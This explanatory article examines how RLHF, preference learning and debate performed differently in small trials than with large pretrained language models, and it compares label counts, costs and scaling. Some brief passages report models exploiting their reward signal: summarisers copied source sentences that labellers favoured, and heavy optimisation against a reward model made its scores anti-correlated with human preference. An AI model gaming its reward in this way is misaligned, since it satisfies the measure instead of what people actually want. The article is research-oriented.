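# Alignment methods that worked better with large pretrained models than small trials suggested

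## What does it mean for a small trial to underrate an alignment method?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. An alignment method is a procedure for doing this, such as extra training on human judgments or having one system point out another's errors. Researchers usually test a new method on something small first, because small experiments are cheap and easy to repeat. Several methods looked weak, expensive or harmful in these tests but later did much better with large language models. Whether the small tests were misleading depends a lot on what was small about them and what they measured.

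### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which developers run the network over a huge general body of unlabeled text and keep adjusting the parameters so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained seven models, from 13 million (13M) to 52 billion (52B) parameters. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, with about a tenth from Python code. Because the seven models share a design and training data, differences between them are fairly good evidence about the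 effect of size.

Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing text but not necessarily helpful. Two common ways to adapt it are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt puts instructions or sample conversations before the user's question and leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Askell and colleagues illustrate how the effects differ: a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will expect 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list will not expect a new text to begin with 64.

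### Learning from preferences

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a formula for it. Preference learning uses this ability by training models on comparisons, each a human judgment of which of two or more outputs is best.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the version that current practice descends from and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. An agent acted in the game or simulation, producing short video clips. A person watched two clips and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks by scoring each clip. The agent used the reward model's scores to train by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at a higher score.

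The link between scores and choices is a simple formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

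The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scored attempts, and Christiano and colleagues judged that having people score them all would be too expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason for using a reward model with language models, where people supply some comparisons and the reward model then scores attempts in their place.

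Applied to a pretrained language model, this method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) lists the usual stages: fine-tuning on examples that people wrote or annotated, training the reward model on comparisons, and then reinforcement learning against that reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how developers build it by replacing the fine-tuned model's last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from its starting point. The model that writes the answers and the model that scores them therefore both start out pretrained, unlike the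 2017 agents and their reward models.

### Debate before a judge

RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure for questions where people can't do this. Two debaters receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A less capable or less informed judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning.

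Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare the holidays as a whole. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than the set of problems whose answers such a judge could check alone. With real judges, the method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which only experiments can test.

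Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned their consultants the wrong answer half of the time. The debaters and consultants had read the story that the questions were about, but the judge had not. This information gap stands in for the situation researchers worry about, where the debaters are cleverer than the judge.

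### Ways for a trial to be small

A trial can be small in at least five ways, which need not occur together: the model may have had no pretraining, it may have few parameters, the task may be simple, the participants may be unskilled, or the format may be too short for the method to work.

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on a small scale, using pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, claimed it showed different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only those pixels. The debaters were an untrained search procedure, and the debate used no language.

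*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with no AI debaters. Fourteen experienced freelance writers each read stories of about 5,000 words and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for a right or a wrong answer, with supporting quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and one argument for each side. The questions were hard and the writers were competent, but the trial was small in its format, in the time judges had, and perhaps in their motivation. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes for each judgment.

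At the other extreme, a trial can be small only in its model's parameter count. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to pretrained models of a range of sizes and gave them all the same tests.

| Trial | Model | Task | People | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | No pretraining, very small reward networks | Atari games, simulated robots | Mostly contractors with short instructions | Pairs of clips, one to two seconds each |
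| Irving and colleagues | No pretraining, small classifier as judge | Recognising digits | None | Four or six pixels |
| Bai and colleagues, smaller models | Pretrained, few parameters | General language tests | Crowdworkers | Open-ended conversations |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | None | Hard reading questions | Experienced writers, crowdworker judges | One argument a side, 90 seconds |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | None | Hard reading questions | Hired writers, selected judges | One counter-argument added, five minutes |

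If a small trial underrated a method because of the trial's format, a larger model alone would not have fixed the problem. If a later trial succeeded with both a larger model and a longer format, we could not tell which change was responsible. Isolating the effect of model size requires a series like that of Bai and colleagues, which varies size and keeps everything else the same.

### The method effect

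Large models do better than small ones at most things, with or without an alignment method. To find out what the method contributed, one has to subtract. The method effect at model size N is

E(N) = score with the method at size N − score without it at size N,

for the same model and the same task. A small trial underrates the method if E is larger at the size that matters, meaning the size someone intends to use. The strongest case is a change of sign, where the method does harm in the small model and good in the large one.

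Suppose a model with 100M parameters scores 30 out of 100 on a test, and 27 after alignment training. A model with 50B parameters scores 60 without the training and 65 with it. The method effect is −3 at the small size and +5 at the large one, so anyone who had only the small model would wrongly conclude that the training will damage the large one. The score with the training rose by 38 points between the two sizes, but the score without it also rose by 30, so the method effect changed by 8.

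A second invented method raises the small model's score from 30 to 34 and the large model's from 60 to 62. With the method, the large model scores far higher than the small one, but the method's effect is half as big, 2 points instead of 4, so the small trial overrated it. A chart showing only the scores after alignment would make both methods appear to work better on the larger model.

The subtraction has weaknesses. A large model that already scores 95 cannot gain more than 5 points. E is also noisy, because it is the difference of two uncertain numbers. If the invented test had 200 questions, a score of 30% would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the −3 above would mean little. The effect can also grow because the baseline gets worse. Askell and colleagues measured the toxicity of text that models wrote with and without a prompt of polite and helpful sample conversations. Without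 the prompt, toxicity rose with model size. When the text to be continued was toxic, the prompt's reduction in toxicity also rose with size, and they remarked that such methods may be harder to evaluate on small models. Part of that increase presumably came from the larger models having more toxicity to remove.

Trials with human debaters have no model size N to vary, but the same subtraction works with debate length or debater skill in place of N.

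### Benefit, labour and damage

So far "score" has meant a measure of what the method is supposed to improve. A small trial can misjudge that benefit, the human labour the method requires, or the damage it does to a model's other abilities, and an error in one estimate is little evidence of errors in the others. For example, a trial might correctly estimate how well a preference method works but greatly overestimate how many human comparisons it needs per unit of improvement once the model is pretrained.

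*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) similarly distinguishes the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target from the capability the model loses in the process. Canale measures effort in training data or computing, which is only loosely related to human labour. Reanalysing public data on text classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models, he estimated that the computing needed to hold attacks below a 10% success rate grows as N to the power 0.60, where N is model size. A model ten times larger then needs about four times as much computing, which is more in absolute terms but less relative to the model's size. The same ambiguity applies to human labour, so a claim that a method takes less effort with scale ought to specify whether the effort is absolute or relative to model size.

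Damage to a model's other abilities is called an alignment tax, and a gain in them an alignment bonus. The sign change is best documented for these effects. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the average test scores of their small models but raised those of their 13B and 52B models on questions posed without worked examples. They warned that naively extrapolating from small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

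### A judgment made in hindsight

Nobody can call a method underrated until a larger experiment exists, and by then it is easy to interpret the earlier result in light of the later one. Some early trials were reported as successes, including those by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Irving and colleagues in 2018. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate, a gain of 29.5 points. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called those results promising and asked for evidence that truth keeps its advantage where statements are harder to check. If anything, debates in ordinary language have had trouble matching the digit result.

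The reading-comprehension trials fit the pattern better. In the two-turn version, judges under the milder penalty for wrong answers were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also read arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year later Michael and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the earlier one, reported 84% accuracy for debate against 74% for consultancy on questions from the same collection. The two studies used different baselines, so comparing them does not show that the short trials underrated debate by a dozen points. The earlier judges could look at the story and had honest quotations, whereas the later judges never saw the story and, in consultancy sessions, faced an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The later baseline was therefore probably easier to beat. The later debaters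 were also better trained and had as many rounds as the judge allowed. These differences, none of which involves model size, could each have contributed to the improvement.

Researchers kept testing debate after a null result. Parrish and colleagues wrote that their single-turn study was not strong evidence against debate in general, suggested that several turns might be needed, and later tested two turns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate improved the verdicts of weaker AI judges in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

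## How many human comparisons does preference learning need?

Researchers usually measure the human labour in preference learning by counting comparisons, but the counts mean little unless we also know how long each comparison took and how much behaviour the model learned from the whole set. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot one task. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used 64,832 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train large pretrained models to summarise Reddit posts. By count alone, preference learning needed much more labour when researchers moved it to large pretrained models.

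### From a choice to a change in behaviour

The formula that turns scores into predicted choices is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues had the reward model score every moment and added up the scores to get r for the clip.

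Training fits the scores to people's choices by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is −log P(the choice the person made). Suppose the person chose A. If the reward model scores A one point above B, it gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the other is obviously better, and the plain formula assigns almost no probability to such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

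Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the procedure to pretrained language models. For each prompt, people picked the best of four outputs. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model as the training went on. They combined the reward model's score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model into a single quantity for the language model to maximise:

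R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that setting, an output that has become 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.35 points. A lead of 0.35 points corresponds to a 59% preference, so the reward model has to favour the output at least that much for the change to be worthwhile.

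The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable for outputs like the ones people compared. To see what happens beyond that range, Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of models increasingly strongly against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

For a given reward model, the best possible result has a simple form. Ziegler and colleagues give it as

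π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

which means that each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. An output that the starting model would never write has probability zero and stays there. So RLHF on a language model reweights things the model could already have written, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 began by pressing buttons at random.

### Robots and Atari games

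Christiano and colleagues ran their first tests on eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison. With 700 comparisons per task and no access to the task's true reward, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained directly on that reward.

They also ran the experiments with a simulated person, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, a real person's comparison was typically worth between half and one simulated comparison, depending on the task. On one task, real people's comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

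Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the game score. With simulated answers, agents came close to matching score-trained agents in *BeamRider* and *Pong* after 3,300 comparisons, but never did in *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. In the driving game *Enduro*, human answers worked better than the game score with the same kind of learning algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of *Qbert* are confusing and hard to judge. They did only one run per game with human answers, so bad luck could explain a failure on any single game.

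In the study's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright every time. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so the researchers trained the robot by answering 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour. The researchers knew exactly what they wanted and how the algorithm worked, so contractors might have needed to answer more comparisons.

Preference learning did not look expensive in the small trial. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. If the trial misled anyone about how much labour preference learning needs, it was because each set of labels trained an agent to play only one game, from scratch.

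A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, reduced the human labour by adding recordings of an expert player. Their agent first learned to imitate the expert and then improved through comparisons. They tested nine games with between about 1,100 and 6,800 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Qbert*, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

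Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. An agent that wanders near the start produces clips that are about equally bad, so human comparisons of them provide no useful information.

But most of these results came from simulated answers. When Ibarz and colleagues used real contractors, the agents did clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, and better only in *Beamrider*. Some contractors tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues also gave the reward model pretrained image-processing layers, which did not significantly improve results. In 2018, the Atari work alone gave little reason to expect that pretraining would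 reduce the number of comparisons needed.

### Style and copying

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774M-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In their easier tasks, which concerned style, the model continued a short book excerpt for a sentence or so. Contractors picked the most positive of four continuations or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. Labellers preferred continuations from models trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices instead gave no clear improvement.

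Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to reward style. They relied on the drift penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the starting model was already good at both. So the model only had to learn a preference among sentences it could already write. Its training used 5,000 choices, roughly the number that Christiano and colleagues used for one Atari game.

Preference learning worked less well for summarization. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 four-way choices between summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles. Labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the models had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries whole from the source. Labellers slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that copied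 the first three sentences, choosing it over the trained model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and it is quicker to check that a sentence is copied than to check that a paraphrase is right. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying instead of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source themselves and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate.

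They also trained a version starting from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. This version copied far less. Only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences came whole from the source, but just 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. The 774M model was accurate when it copied but often made errors when it paraphrased, and labellers preferred the copied summaries.

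Part of the problem was that labellers and researchers often disagreed about which output was best. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on positive continuations. The researchers also trained the reward model on comparisons as they arrived, so it might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers before anyone identified that labeller.

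### Better summaries from a similar number of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, returned to Reddit posts with models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters. They reported that labellers preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was fine-tuned only on human-written summaries. The 6.7B model did significantly better than the 1.3B model.

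Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7B parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The number of comparisons had hardly changed since 2019, but a lot else had:

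- **Labellers.** Recruits went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast and accurate enough, answered questions in a shared chat room, and fired the worst performers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they took each to mean without having seen the post.
- **Collection.** Comparisons came in large batches, with retraining between batches, which left time to check their quality.
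- **Starting point.** Reinforcement learning began from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries.
- **Algorithm.** The network that estimates future reward during training no longer shared parameters with the model that writes the summaries. Sharing them can damage the pretrained model early in training.
- **Question.** Labellers chose between two summaries, where the earlier ones had picked the best of four.

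In 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 77% isn't directly comparable to the 46% of 2019, because guessing between two options gives 50%. A fairer benchmark is how often researchers agreed with each other, which labellers fell well short of in 2019 but matched in 2020.

So many things changed between the two studies that we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to model size. Model size probably had little to do with the decline in copying, because Ziegler and colleagues had already got rid of most copying on Reddit by changing the starting point of the same 774M model. That version paraphrased inaccurately. Larger models may well have improved accuracy, but so may labellers who read more carefully.

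Labellers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time in 2019 and 61% of the time in 2020 for the 1.3B model. The 2020 summaries weren't worse, but the labellers, the posts and the permitted length had all changed, so comparing the two percentages would be a misleading way to measure progress.

Some comparisons within the 2020 study are fairer. The 1.3B and 6.7B RLHF models used the same training procedure and the same human comparisons, so the difference between their final scores is evidence about the effect of size, although the reward model grew along with the model writing the summaries. The benefit from RLHF could have grown by less than the final score, since a bigger model may also summarise better without RLHF.

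In the 61% against 43% result, the supervised model was larger, but the RLHF model used more human labour. The supervised model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The RLHF model started from the same kind of training and then also learned from nearly 65,000 paid judgments. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries as a baseline. The human comparisons therefore helped a lot, but we don't know whether they helped more than spending the same money on good examples would have.

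### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended preference learning from one task to the range of tasks customers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including writing stories, brainstorming, answering questions and rewriting text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters.

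Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the original 175B GPT-3. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

These figures combine the effects of the rankings and the written answers. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the 175B model trained only on the written answers, so the rankings had a substantial effect of their own, though a smaller one than the 85% suggests.

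Two checks make the preference results more credible. Most test prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who hadn't produced any training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. (Its losses on some standard benchmarks are a separate matter from the number of labels.)

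Labels are harder to count here than in the earlier studies because people ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. People therefore gave the model a little more information than the number of prompts suggests, but far less than the number of pairs suggests.

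### What the labels bought

| Trial | One judgment | Number | What the judgments trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Better of two clips | 700 | One task |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Better of two clips | 5,500 | One game |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Better of two clips, mostly simulated | 1,100 to 6,800 | One game, usually with demonstrations |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Best of four continuations | 5,000 | One style |
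| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Best of four summaries | 60,000 | Summaries of one kind of text, mostly copied |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 64,832 | Reddit summaries, with transfer to news |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of four to nine outputs | About 33,000 | Following many kinds of instruction |

Language experiments did not use fewer human labels than Atari experiments. The smallest used about as many judgments as one Atari game, and the others used several times more. Counting pairs instead of judgments changes the comparison only among the summarisation experiments. Picking the best of four gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 60,000 choices from 2019 contain 180,000 pairs, nearly three times as many as Stiennon and colleagues used a year later.

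The Atari study by Christiano and colleagues and the language study by Ziegler and colleagues both replaced people with a program that had a known reward, and measured how many answers it took to do nearly as well as training on that reward directly. It took around 700 for the robots, 3,300 for the two easiest Atari games, and 20,000 to 60,000 for writing positive text with a pretrained model of 124M parameters. A pretrained model can therefore need more answers than an agent that starts from nothing. This doesn't show that pretraining was useless, because the language reward was itself a neural network trained on product reviews, and presumably much harder to learn than a game score.

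A set of labels produced a wider range of behaviour in large pretrained models than in the earlier game-playing agents. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons for each game. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts could also summarise news articles, almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used about six times as many judgments as one Atari game had taken, plus written answers, to train InstructGPT, which responds sensibly to a very wide range of requests. More than 96% of their data was in English, yet InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. They support this last claim with hand-picked examples but no measurements.

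We can't turn this into a figure for label efficiency, because skill at *Pong* and skill at following instructions have no common unit. The evidence supports a looser claim, that moderately more judgments than were needed for one game were enough to cover a large share of what people ask a language model to do.

The hours of human labour rose much faster than the number of labels. An Atari game took at most about five hours of human time. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours, or about two minutes or more per comparison, because labellers had to read a post and two summaries. The researchers also spent a lot of their own time on quality control.

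The cost of labelling probably fell relative to the cost of the model. The labels for an Atari game cost more than the computing. Ouyang and colleagues say that their data collection and training together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, and the reinforcement learning for their largest model used less than 2% as much computing as its pretraining. A developer who has already paid for the pretrained model can easily afford thousands of hours of labelling, but a small research group may not be able to.

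### Choosing comparisons more carefully

Recent work suggests that these label counts were far from the minimum. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B-parameter Gemma model from Google on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of conventional RLHF on 200,000. Both versions used the same pretrained model and reward models of about the same size, so the saving came from the algorithm.

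Asghari and colleagues' conventional version collects every comparison on outputs of the starting model, fits the reward model once, and then runs reinforcement learning. Their improved version updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so people always judge the model's current kind of output. In earlier attempts at continuous updating, the model tended to improve for a while and then collapse. These methods give a positive training signal to an output that the reward model predicts will win and a negative signal to one that it predicts will lose. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive amount to every signal prevented the collapse.

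They also choose more carefully which responses to compare. For each prompt, the model writes sixteen responses. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair would be preferred, and the algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. One example prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from food is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

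The tenfold saving was measured without human labellers. The labels came from a reward model that was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and had learned from real human judgments. The same reward model also decided which final model was better, so the efficient algorithm may have done well partly by learning the reward model's quirks faster. Real labellers get tired, disagree with each other and misread instructions, as those working for Ziegler and colleagues did. The conventional baseline is also weak. Stiennon and colleagues were already collecting comparisons in batches and retraining in between, and in the experiments by Asghari and colleagues a similar scheme did much better than collecting everything at the start. The saving would be smaller against that scheme.

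Asghari and colleagues also project a saving of 1,000 times, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where w(n) is the rate at which the trained model beats the starting model after n labels, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Because b differs between the methods, the ratio between the numbers of labels they need keeps growing with n. But they had only 200,000 training prompts, so one billion labels is 5,000 times more than anything they tested on the conventional method. A slight error in either b would change the projected saving enormously.

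The idea of asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree goes back to the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it didn't help and slowed down training, so they dropped it. Asghari and colleagues got their best results with a version of it, but they used a hundred small networks to estimate disagreement, while Christiano and colleagues used three, and they tested only one size of model. Their success is a reason to doubt the early verdict, but we can't tell whether the larger model or the better estimate of disagreement made the difference.

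## Why does pretraining make each comparison worth more?

Each comparison gives a reward model at most one bit of information. It shows which of two outputs a labeller preferred, but not why. Suppose a post describes a woman leaving a man, and a labeller prefers a summary that says she left to one that says he did. A network without pretraining would have to learn English grammar from thousands of such comparisons, as well as the fact that a summary should match its post. A pretrained language model can already tell the two summaries apart, because keeping track of who did what helps it predict text, so the comparison only has to indicate that the difference matters.

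Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models could detect who did what in a summary by reversing the roles of the people in human-written summaries. The 1.3B model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 97.2% of the time. Few of the training comparisons can have been between summaries that differed only in who did what, so the models probably didn't learn to detect this from the comparisons. In another test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The 1.3B model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 82.8%, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But Stiennon and colleagues didn't test a reward model without pretraining, so the results don't measure how much pretraining contributed.

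### The value of pretraining in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured that contribution in a simpler setting with no human judgments. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, some had already learned to predict ordinary text, and some had learned from an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

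D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. The constants k, α and β come from the experiments (this β has nothing to do with the drift penalty in RLHF).

| Pretraining | k | α | β | Effect on D_T of a model ten times larger | Increase in fine-tuning data with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.4 times | about 129 times |
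| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 2.4 times | about 9,000 times |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Getting the same increase from fine-tuning data requires multiplying the data by a factor C, where C^0.18 = 10^0.38, so C = 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 129. Hernandez and colleagues treat β as twice α, which gives 100.

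For a model with 100M parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on one million characters of Python, pretraining was worth another 250 million characters of Python by the formula. For a model with 1B parameters and the same data, it was worth 600 million. The smaller model would need 129 million characters of Python to raise its D_T to 600 million. But those characters also teach it Python directly, and if we count that, it catches up at about 67 million. Making the model ten times larger is therefore worth roughly 70 to 130 times as much fine-tuning data.

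Pretraining matters most when fine-tuning data is scarce. In the same example, with one million characters of Python, a model without pretraining would need about 250 characters to match each one used to fine-tune the pretrained model. With ten million characters, the figure falls to about 38. Human comparisons are usually scarce, so pretraining should add the most to the value of each one. Hernandez and colleagues mention people's preferences between summaries as an example of expensive data for which such estimates would be useful.

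"Scaling Laws for Transfer" found that when Python training data was limited, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. If preference learning works the same way, a bigger network without pretraining would have helped the early experiments little.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and warned that their results might not carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning. Their smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch when there was plenty of Python, perhaps because pretraining had made them less adaptable. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula, which includes a "transfer gap" that remains however long pretraining goes on. If that formula is right, more pretraining makes fine-tuning data more valuable only up to a limit. Model size may also be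 the wrong thing to focus on, since *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that, for image tasks, adding pretraining data usually helped more than enlarging the model or adding fine-tuning data.

### How much of the model has to change

Fine-tuning can alter hundreds of millions of parameters, but Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) argue in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that only a few independent adjustments matter, so a few thousand labels don't have to determine every parameter.

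Their method replaces ordinary fine-tuning with

θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where θ₀ is the full list of pretrained parameters, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads those d numbers over the whole model. Training can change only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, for example, the target is 76.5%.

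One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. To learn most of the task, BERT, an early pretrained language model, needed 1,608 adjustable numbers in its base size and 1,037 in its large size. RoBERTa, a similar model, needed 896 in its base size and 207 in its large size, and those 207 numbers take up less than a kilobyte.

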